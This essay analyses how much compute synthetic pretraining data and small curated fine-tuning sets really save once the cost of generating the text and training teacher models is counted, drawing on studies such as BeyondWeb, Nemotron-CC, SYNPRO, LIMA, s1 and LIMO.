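A developer may have to decide which source of mid-training text is worth paying for. A common test is to lower the learning rate over a short run that includes some of the new text and see whether scores improve. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues show in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) that relying on one such run can lead a developer to choose the wrong source.

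The researchers started from a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model and ran this test at six lengths, from 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. A tenth of the text came from the source under test and the rest from the ordinary mixture. To isolate the value of the source, they subtracted the result of an equally long run on the ordinary mixture alone. They then fitted a curve to these differences and plotted the curve against the compute spent obtaining the text, with and without the compute for training on that text.

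For medical questions, web text rephrased by a language model helped more at small budgets than text selected by a quality classifier. The benefit of the rephrased text soon levelled off, probably because it was less varied, and the selected text was better at larger budgets. In mathematics, the ranking of two synthetic datasets also changed with the budget, though less clearly. Most of these measurements come from single runs, so the exact budget at which one source overtakes another is uncertain.

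Such a decision depends partly on the price of the text, which is easy to miscalculate. Ostapenko and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model could cost $500,000 to $1 million. But the figures they give, 1.4 × 10²² FLOP on chips that perform 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and rent for $2 an hour, come to only about $26,000. The true cost is probably higher than $26,000, because chips rarely reach that speed when generating text, but an error of this size could easily change which source looks cheaper.

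## How much does synthetic data save once its own cost is counted?

A developer who can't find enough good text can have a language model write some. In published comparisons, adding such text to a training set has cut training compute by a factor of about 3 to 10. Most of these figures leave out the compute used to write the text. This omission matters little when a small model writes for a much larger one, but when a large model writes for a small one, writing the text can take more compute than it saves.

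### Writing new text from prompts

In generator-driven synthetic data, the facts come from the generating model's own knowledge. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. *It's All Training* recounts that Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia, an open dataset in the same style, contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, all written by the open model Mixtral-8x7B from prompts that cover a fixed list of topics.

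In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made textbooks of this kind in two steps. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a web page and asked it to outline a ten-chapter textbook on the same subject, for schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. The model then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, usually in about 450 tokens. Because the web page supplied little more than the subject, the model's own factual errors could end up in the textbook.

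### Rewriting existing text

In source rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, keeping the facts and changing only how they are presented. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) introduced a method called WRAP. An ordinary chat model rewrites web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and the new model trains on both the originals and the rewritten versions. On C4, a noisy web dataset, this made pretraining about three times faster.

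Nvidia used rephrasing on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first sorted Common Crawl pages into five quality levels. A 12-billion-parameter model then rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It rewrote the best pages in five ways: as a Wikipedia-style article, questions and answers, a shorter passage, a text containing only the useful knowledge, and a list of facts. The researchers cut the pages into short segments because the model left out details from long texts. This produced about 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, which they added to 4.4 trillion tokens of real text.

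Su and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset under test. The model trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which includes real and synthetic data, scored 59.0 on MMLU, against 53.4 for the one trained on DCLM. They don't give a compute multiplier, and their result includes the effect of better filtering as well as that of synthetic data.

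Rewriting web text can achieve much of what generator-driven text such as Cosmopedia does. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them filtered web text. The average score was 45.5 when the other half repeated that web text, 46.7 when it was plain summaries of the text, and 47.1 when it was Cosmopedia. Both kinds of synthetic text contain more information per token than the web text, which may explain most of Cosmopedia's benefit.

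### The 7.7× from BeyondWeb

DatologyAI's own dataset, BeyondWeb, has one of the largest savings on record. It consists of web pages that a model has rewritten in many formats and styles. DatologyAI compared it with other datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. The reference model read only RedPajama, a web dataset with very little filtering. For the others, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama:

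| Synthetic text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6 |
| WRAP (questions and answers) | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-Synth | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7 |

The BeyondWeb model reached the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, a multiplier of 7.7. It needed 66.2 billion tokens, a multiplier of 2.7, to match the model trained with Nemotron-Synth, the part of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text that came from high-quality pages.

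Rephrasing does not account for all of the 7.7, because DatologyAI started from a filtered part of DCLM, which was already much better than RedPajama. Its smaller experiments suggest how much rephrasing contributed. Half the training text was always high-quality web text. The average score was 45.6 when the other half was unfiltered, 48.6 when it was rewritten from low-quality pages, and 49.2 when it was rewritten from high-quality pages. BeyondWeb reached 50.4. In these runs, rewriting mattered more than the choice of pages to rewrite. DatologyAI did not report an 8-billion-parameter run on the filtered DCLM text without rewriting, which would have shown how much rewriting contributed at that size.

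The 2.7 figure is a better guide to what BeyondWeb adds to existing methods, since Nemotron-Synth also comes from filtered pages. But DatologyAI sells data curation, and its product includes the system that made BeyondWeb, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Some of its choices favour the reference, however, such as tuning the training settings only on RedPajama.

### Rephrased text works best in a mixture

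Kang and colleagues ran a larger and more independent test. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either generated textbooks or web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They measured each model's loss on 15 collections of human-written text, including books, patents and research papers.

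Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. But with large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. They extended their fitted curves to 8 trillion tokens, so this speedup may be partly extrapolated.

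Their result is compatible with DatologyAI's, because BeyondWeb made up only 40% of the text DatologyAI trained on. It also suggests that rephrased text does more than teach the format of benchmark questions, since learning that format would not help a model predict patents or novels.

Mixtures may do better partly because every source has gaps. Kang and colleagues found that some tokens common in the test text, including foreign words and double line breaks, were rare or missing in each training set, and that models predicted those tokens badly. A mixture covers more of these tokens. When the researchers tried finer proportions, the best share was always about 30% for Wikipedia-style text, but for textbooks it was often below 5% in small runs.

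The benefit of synthetic text also seemed to depend on model size. With 50 billion training tokens, a 67% share of rephrased text became slightly worse than a 33% share as models grew, and the advantage of adding textbooks shrank. These trends come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Adding the compute used to write the text

The net multiplier includes the compute for generating the text:

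net multiplier = C_ref / (C_train + C_gen)

C_ref is the compute needed to reach a given score with the reference dataset. C_train is the compute needed to reach the same score with the new dataset, and C_gen is the compute used to generate the synthetic part of the new dataset.

For BeyondWeb, the 6ND rule gives the training compute. The reference run took 6 × 8 billion × 180 billion, or 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the BeyondWeb run needed 1.11 × 10²¹ FLOP to match it. To estimate C_gen, assume that the rewriting model had 8 billion parameters and that each prompt was as long as the text it produced. About 9.3 billion of the 23.2 billion tokens were synthetic, so the rewriter processed 18.6 billion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, this took about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The net multiplier is

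(8.64 × 10²¹) / (1.11 × 10²¹ + 0.30 × 10²¹) ≈ 6.1

In general, if m is the multiplier before generation is counted,

net multiplier = m / (1 + s × M × (1 + p) / (3 × N))

Here s is the synthetic share of the training text, M is the size of the rewriter, N is the size of the model in training, and p is the number of prompt tokens per token written. The formula assumes that the model reads the synthetic text once. With m = 7.7, s = 0.4 and p = 1, it gives:

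| Rewriter | 1-billion model | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | 2.5 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

A multiplier of 0.4 means the synthetic text increases total compute by a factor of 2.5. The true value of m probably varies with both sizes, so the table shows only the effect of the compute used to write the text.

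This correction is large for Kang and colleagues' result because they used a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, while their experiments on data budgets trained 1-billion-parameter models. If the prompts were as long as the outputs, their multiplier of 5 to 10 falls to about 2 to 4. It falls further if the source pages were longer than the rewritten versions.

Nemotron-CC, like FineWeb, is free to download, so many developers can benefit from the compute used to make it. Based on the token counts Su and colleagues report, generating all of its synthetic text took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, but only 15% of the compute for their longest run, which used 15 trillion tokens.

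### How small can the rewriter be?

C_gen is proportional to the size of the rewriter, so developers would like to use the smallest one that works. Kang and colleagues compared three Llama 3 models as rewriters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better than text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and in the Wikipedia style it was worse. DatologyAI found that increasing the rewriter beyond 3 billion parameters brought only small further gains.

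*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewriting models with only about 1 billion parameters often gave the best results for the compute used when the prompt asked for a structured format, such as a table. The experiment that used the least compute took 8 GPU-days, while one with a 27-billion-parameter rewriter took over 15 GPU-months. The final dataset, FinePhrase, took 24 times less compute to produce than REWIRE, an earlier rephrased dataset, and contained more tokens.

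### Measured costs

Counting operations understates the computing resources needed to generate synthetic data. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once, but a model has to generate text one token at a time, which usually leaves much of the chip idle. Hours of chip time are therefore a better measure.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) timed training and rephrasing on H100 chips. Training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2.2 billion tokens took 19.2 hours, and rephrasing the same amount of text with a model of the same design took 21.3 hours. Based on the number of operations, rephrasing should have taken only about two-thirds as long as training. If the same ratio holds for larger models, BeyondWeb's net multiplier falls from 6.1 to about 5.3.

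That measurement used the rephrasing method from *RePro* (2025), a paper by the same researchers that includes a more direct test. They trained a reference model with as much total compute as the RePro model and its rewriter had used together. Its training covered 115.2 billion tokens, drawn from the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original pool. The RePro model still scored higher in all five task categories, so its net multiplier against this reference was above 1.

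Yu and Xiong's newer system, SYNPRO, is for developers who have plenty of compute but little text. A model first trains on the available text and rewritten versions of it until it stops improving. The system then trains a 1-billion-parameter generator to write text that is clear, faithful to the source and useful to the model at that point. The generator writes new text, and the cycle repeats about three times.

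In one test, a 400-million-parameter model had only 0.8 billion tokens of real text to train on. Repeating them gave the same score as training on 6.6 billion fresh tokens. With SYNPRO, the score matched training on 34.1 billion fresh tokens, which Yu and Xiong report as a 5.2× gain. This saves text, not compute, because the model had to process 48 billion tokens to reach that score.

The whole SYNPRO run took 221 H100 hours, of which 162 went on pretraining, 33 on writing synthetic text and 26 on training the generator. Training on 34.1 billion fresh tokens would have taken about 115 hours, so SYNPRO's net compute multiplier relative to fresh text is about 0.5. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model it is about 0.8, partly because writing and generator training took up a smaller share of the total, 19% instead of 27%. A developer with no fresh text left may still find SYNPRO worthwhile, because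 the models trained on repeated text stopped improving before they reached SYNPRO's scores.

*It's All Training* gives some of the fullest accounts of the compute used for an entirely synthetic training set. Its 600-million-parameter model took 843 H100 hours to train. Generating the text took 6,145 hours, which the paper divides equally among the four models trained on it. Adding this model's share of 1,536 hours brings its total to 2,379, compared with about 945 for the model trained on Wikipedia and 1,019 for the one trained on educational PDFs.

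The synthetic text may have been worth this extra compute, because the model trained on it led the others by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. If scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 2.5 times the compute would have added only about 4 points to the other models' scores. A developer who generated all the text to train a single model would have used about seven times as much compute, enough to add 8 or 9 points at the same rate. But these compute figures exclude more than 81,000 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples used to train the smaller generators.

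Some studies don't count the compute used to write the synthetic text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* excludes it because paraphrasing can run separately from training. Running it separately may save time, but it uses just as much compute. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) estimates the best loss a model could reach with unlimited compute for writing and training. Such studies can show how much synthetic data improves a model when text is scarce, but not how much compute it saves.

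### Should most compute go to data?

The Hugging Face article *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* argues that developers of open models should put most of their compute into selecting, rewriting and generating text. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* makes the same case. Both rely on reported multipliers of 6 to 9.

The article calculates how much a developer could spend on data without using more compute overall. If better data has a multiplier of m, training needs only 1/m of the original compute, which leaves a share of

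1 − 1/m

for work on the data. With a multiplier of 6, that is 83%. A developer who spends this much has saved no compute at all, however. If a share a of the budget goes to data, the net multiplier is m × (1 − a). With m = 6, spending 80% on data gives a net multiplier of only 1.2, while getting the same data for 20% of the budget would give 4.8. The formula therefore sets an upper limit on spending. The best amount depends on how much m rises with each further hour spent on data, which neither the formula nor the reported multipliers can show.

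The multipliers of 6 to 9 are also less consistent than they look. The list includes the 8× for FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, but Chen and colleagues' 1.5× on the broader CORE tasks would put the upper limit at only 33%. The article also says that the project behind *It's All Training* spent 95% of its compute on data, but according to the project's later accounts, 67% of its chip hours went to generating text and 31% to training models.

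The article is more convincing about reuse. A dataset can serve several generations of models, even though each model is often out of date within a year. If three models use the same dataset, each accounts for only a third of the compute used to make it. Arcee AI used over a million GPU-hours to write more than 8 trillion tokens for its Trinity models. That much compute would be hard to justify for one small model, but much easier to justify for a 400-billion-parameter model and its successors.

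### When to count the teacher's training

None of these calculations includes the compute used to train the model that writes the text, often called the teacher. Including it can turn a saving into an increase. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If BERT's training compute is left out, this is a multiplier of about 33. A developer who had to train BERT first would use 103% of BERT's compute in total and get a slightly worse model.

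A developer who downloads an existing model to use as the teacher can ignore the compute used to train it, because that training has already happened. A developer who trains a teacher only to generate synthetic data should count all of its training compute, and one who also uses the teacher for other purposes should count a share.

If BeyondWeb's rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 83 times as much as the reference run. The BeyondWeb data saves about 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per run the size of the reference run, so it would take about 100 such runs to save as much compute as the rewriter's training used. But the rewriter's training would add less than 1% to the compute for a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

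The teacher also matters for forecasting, because training on a better model's text spreads existing abilities without advancing the frontier. Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a competitor uses text from it to train an equally good model with 3 × 10²⁴, about a thirtieth of the compute. The leading developer can't use the same method to train a model 30 times more efficiently at the next level of ability, because there is no better model to learn from. A trend based on smaller models catching up will therefore include gains that aren't available at the frontier.

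Distillation and synthetic data are unlikely to explain all measured progress. According to Epoch AI's essay, some studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast improvement.

Rephrasing also depends less on a stronger teacher, since the facts come from the source documents. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a 70-billion-parameter rewriter did not beat an 8-billion one, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge. Yu and Xiong tested this more directly by using their own 400-million-parameter model as the generator for SYNPRO. They kept most of the gain without a stronger generator, as the result was equal to training on 32.0 billion fresh tokens, compared with 34.1 billion for the usual generator. Other companies' models still helped to judge the generated text, so the model did not learn entirely from itself.

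Checking synthetic text can also allow a model trained on it to outperform the model that generated it. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* gives the example of a generator that solves only 5% of hard problems. If a program can recognise the correct solutions, a developer can keep only those, and the resulting training set is far more reliable than the generator. This works for mathematics and code, where programs can check answers, but not for most of what people write about.

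### Can training on model-written text make models worse?

Text written by a model tends to be less varied than the text the model was trained on. Suppose one document in a thousand covers some rare subject. If a model that reproduces these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers it. A new model trained only on those documents would have no information about the subject, so its output would not cover it either. Over several generations of models trained this way, rare material gradually disappears and errors accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse.

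Kang and colleagues summarise the main evidence for model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the first formal account, for models trained repeatedly on their own output. Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even one round of training on synthetic data can do harm. In one of their experiments, making 1% of the training text synthetic hurt a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They expected larger models to be harmed less, but still to be harmed. Kang and colleagues object that the theory describes very simple models and that the language experiments are far from normal pretraining.

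Their own results do not support the strongest version of the claim. Mixing in rephrased text improved models, even when it made up 67% of the mix. Synthetic textbooks fit the prediction better, since they raised the loss on many kinds of text. But that may not be collapse, because a model trained only on textbooks would probably predict film subtitles or court opinions badly even if humans had written the textbooks.

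The generator's faithfulness to its source seems to matter a great deal. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning and checked whether the rewritten versions stayed in the same groups. With an ordinary 1-billion-parameter generator, 42% did, compared with 99% after SYNPRO's training. When turning documents into questions and answers, the ordinary generator was faithful to the source 35% of the time and the trained one 96%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the final training set was equivalent to 13.8 billion fresh tokens instead of 34.1 billion. The trained generator's text was still slightly more predictable than human writing.

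Variety in the prompts helps too. *It's All Training* found that asking one large model for questions with a rotating set of instructions produced a narrow range of phrasings, so it drew the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of reader and several other features at random for each request. Its models still did much worse than models trained on the web at some tests of broad knowledge, probably because all the text came from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources.

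Developers can also limit the loss of rare material by keeping the original text. Kang and colleagues' best mixtures were about 70% real text. SYNPRO keeps all of its real text and adds each new set of synthetic text to the earlier ones, and it did worse when Yu and Xiong discarded the earlier sets. These experiments cover at most a few rounds of synthetic writing, so we can't tell from them what will happen as web crawls fill up with text that comes from many generations of models and that developers can't easily separate from human writing.

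## What do small curated fine-tuning sets save?

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text, but it often responds poorly to questions and instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token, as in pretraining. For reasoning models, the response includes a reasoning trace, which is the working that comes before the answer.

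Developers often fine-tune models on hundreds of thousands of examples, but several well-known studies got good results with about a thousand carefully chosen ones. Small sets save a lot of labour and make experiments much faster. They hardly reduce the total compute needed to create a model, because fine-tuning accounts for so little of it.

### How researchers chose a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea in *LIMA*, where they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an older instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a consistent style.

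People who compared answers to 300 prompts rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. In tests with a smaller model, selecting better examples raised ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, but using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not.

LIMA mainly taught a model how to talk to users. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried the same approach with hard mathematics and science. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba could already solve, which left 24,496. The final set of 1,000 combined 384 questions they had picked earlier from sources they trusted with others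 drawn from the 24,496 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on this set and on several alternatives. The tests were the 2024 AIME competition, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions):

| Examples used | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
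| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all the criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's advantage over the chosen 1,000 examples on AIME runs from −13 to +20 points, so the other 58,000 examples could have helped a lot or done harm. The 56.7% that Dohmatob and colleagues cite for the small set is not comparable with the full set's 53.3%, because Muennighoff and colleagues reached it by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it reason for longer. Without that, the small set scored slightly lower than the full one.

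Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used only 817 examples. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models usually solved. For the remaining problems they gathered solutions from people and from several models, and chose ones that explained the difficult steps and checked their own work often. The same Qwen2.5 model rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. (Muennighoff and colleagues had measured 26.7% on AIME for the same model before fine-tuning, which shows how much these scores depend on the test conditions.)

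Ye and colleagues' main comparison is with fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from a collection called NuminaMath, which gave an AIME score of 6.5%. That is a very weak baseline, because the model did better with no fine-tuning at all. Fine-tuning on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 examples with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is a stronger baseline and gave 50.2%.

Even this baseline may be weaker than it should be. Ye and colleagues' results average 70.4% for OpenThoughts-114k and 81.3% for LIMO across AIME, MATH-500 and the AMC competition. But Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), who created OpenThoughts-114k, report in *OpenThoughts* that their own 32-billion-parameter model trained on it averages 83.7% on the same three tests. LIMO's lead may therefore come from differences in training or testing rather than from better examples.

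### Why 800 times fewer examples is not a multiplier of 800

The 1,000 examples in *s1* contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model made five passes through them. By the 6ND rule, fine-tuning took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If Qwen2.5 read 10 trillion tokens, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 400,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

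DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples written with the help of R1. If those examples were as long as the ones in *s1* and the model also made five passes, this took about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose the two fine-tuned models were equally good. The compute multiplier of the smaller set would be

(1.92 × 10²⁴ + 3.6 × 10²¹) / (1.92 × 10²⁴ + 4.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.002

An 800-fold cut in examples therefore reduces the total by about 0.2%, and eliminating them entirely would save barely more.

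A small curated set can cut most of the training cost for someone who downloads a free model and pays only for fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 7 H100 hours to fine-tune on 1,000 examples and 394, or 56 times as many, to fine-tune on all 59,000. At $2 an hour, that is $14 instead of $788. The saving is useful for a student but negligible for a company that has just spent millions on pretraining.

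Fine-tuning on fewer examples doesn't always save compute, because a model may need more passes through them. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 128 passes through 400 examples beat a single pass through 51,200 by 12 to 26 points on AIME and GPQA, using roughly the same compute. One pass was therefore too few, but 400 examples may still be worse than 51,200 if a developer also repeats the larger set.

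Small reasoning sets also increase the compute a model uses for each answer, because they train it to reason at length. In *LIMO*, models trained on better solutions wrote longer responses. But extra compute doesn't fully explain the improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5 model answer each question up to 64 times and took its most common answer, and it still did worse than the fine-tuned model.

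### Was the ability there already?

Zhou and colleagues suggested that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches them which style to use with people. Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues extend this idea to reasoning. In their view, a thousand examples can be enough for competition mathematics because pretraining has already given the model the ability to reason, and the examples draw that ability out.

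A small experiment in *LIMA* provides some of the best evidence. The original 1,000 examples were all single-turn. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. The model could have learned what a good conversation looks like from those 30 examples, but not much about the world.

The correctness of the examples also matters less than we would expect if they were teaching the model mathematics. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in *s1* to be correct. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model only on solutions with wrong final answers and another only on solutions with correct ones. After 16 passes through the data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and the other scored 37.3%. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems, which would have made up for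 the errors.

The models partly learned to finish their answers, which matters because an unfinished answer gets no marks, however good the reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues found that models reached the end of their answers 24% of the time after one pass and about 89% of the time after 32 passes.

If fine-tuning only draws out existing abilities, the same examples should help a model with weaker pretraining much less. Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5, an older model with the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5 but less high-quality mathematics and code in its pretraining. After fine-tuning on LIMO's examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5. Small Qwen2.5 models trained on LIMO's examples also did badly, scoring below 10% on the same test in *Input-Time Scaling* (2025).

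These results show that a small set needs a strong base model. A weak model might still learn from a large set, but Ye and colleagues did not test this with Qwen1.5. Guha and colleagues' results suggest that more examples can partly make up for a weak base model. With 100,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 15.0% to 54.3%.

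### Reasoning text in pretraining

Recent models are pretrained on a lot of mathematics. According to Ye and colleagues, Llama 3's pretraining data included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about a quarter of the total and roughly twice the size of Llama 2's entire pretraining set. But the amount can't be the only thing that matters, since Llama 3.1 8B still started at 4.7% on AIME.

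Models probably didn't learn to write long reasoning traces from ordinary web pages. Guha and colleagues trained a fastText classifier to recognise such traces and used it to search a large collection of filtered web text. Even the highest-scoring pages looked nothing like the traces, and the example they print is a short textbook answer about the price of snacks. If Qwen2.5 was trained on long reasoning before fine-tuning, that reasoning may have come from synthetic solutions, which developers can add during mid-training.

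If a developer puts millions of worked solutions into mid-training and then fine-tunes on 1,000, the model still needed millions of solutions, and the compute used to train on them belongs in the total. The small set looks efficient only because the model learned most of the ability in mid-training.

### Leaked questions and borrowed teachers

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checks for this by showing a model only the beginning of a problem and seeing whether it still gives the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the same family as the base model in *s1* and *LIMO*, answered 69% of MATH-500 problems correctly when it saw them in full and 31% when it saw only the first 40% of each problem. On AIME 2024, its score fell only from 18% to 14%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is unlikely to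 explain these results.

The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues report these scores, without any extra thinking time for their own models:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

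Some of the drop in 2025 may reflect harder questions, since R1 also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%. The 50.0% for s1.1 shows that a model trained on a small set can solve new problems, not just repeat old answers.

For s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept s1's 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. This was the only planned change, and the AIME 2025 score nearly doubled. So the model learns a way of working from the examples, beyond being reminded to think before it answers. R1 acquired that way of working through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. As with synthetic pretraining text, a full account of the compute should include a share of what was used to train the teacher model.

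"Less is more" describes the final training run better than the whole project, because choosing the examples also takes compute. To find 1,000 good ones, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write solutions to all 59,029 questions, about 200 million tokens in total, and had two Qwen models attempt them. Ye and colleagues started with far more problems. Even a single 500-token attempt by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 10 million problems would have taken 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 15 times as much as the fine-tuning in *s1*.

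### Does accuracy keep rising with more examples?

For smaller models, it clearly does. In over 1,000 experiments, Guha and colleagues compared ways to choose questions, teachers and solutions, then used the best ones to build OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million examples. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, taken from separate experiments, show the effect of size:

| Examples from OpenThoughts3 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
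|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

The gains are large on AIME but small on MATH-500 once the model has seen 100,000 examples. Researchers who tested only on MATH-500 could easily conclude that more data was pointless. Dohmatob and colleagues similarly observed that more examples continue to improve performance on the hardest AIME questions.

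Guha and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the examples from LIMO and s1.1, and OpenThoughts3 gave better results across dataset sizes. The evidence for 32-billion-parameter models is less clear. In the AIME table above, s1.1 matches DeepSeek's model with about 1,000 examples instead of 800,000, and both were trained on R1's outputs. But *s1* quotes 72.6% on AIME 2024 for what appears to be the same DeepSeek model, far above the 58.3% in that table. With only 30 questions and such different scores for one model, it is hard to tell how much the other 799,000 examples helped.

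Careful selection still matters in large sets. Guha and colleagues found that, with the number of examples held constant, taking code questions from the best two sources rather than the best 16 raised the average score by about 5 points. Keeping only difficult questions, or ones that needed long answers, also helped. But filtering out wrong solutions worked no better than keeping every solution, so they skipped that step.

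Adding poor examples can be useless or harmful. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a varied set of mixed quality barely changed the average score and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points, while adding 0.4% more examples, all of high quality, helped. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the benefit of longer training depended on the teacher model that wrote the solutions. When they quadrupled the number of training updates, the best average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but fell slightly with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

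Recent papers still disagree about how many examples to use. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fewer than 1,000 are often enough and that more can do harm. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports that its method, which teaches models to recover from their own mistakes, improved on most tests as the number of examples grew from 2,000 to 10,000. An ordinary method got worse at the top of that range, falling from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. That drop is fewer than two questions, so it is weak evidence that extra data hurts.

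I think a thousand examples can probably teach a strong model to use what it knows, but improving a smaller model or solving the hardest problems takes many more.

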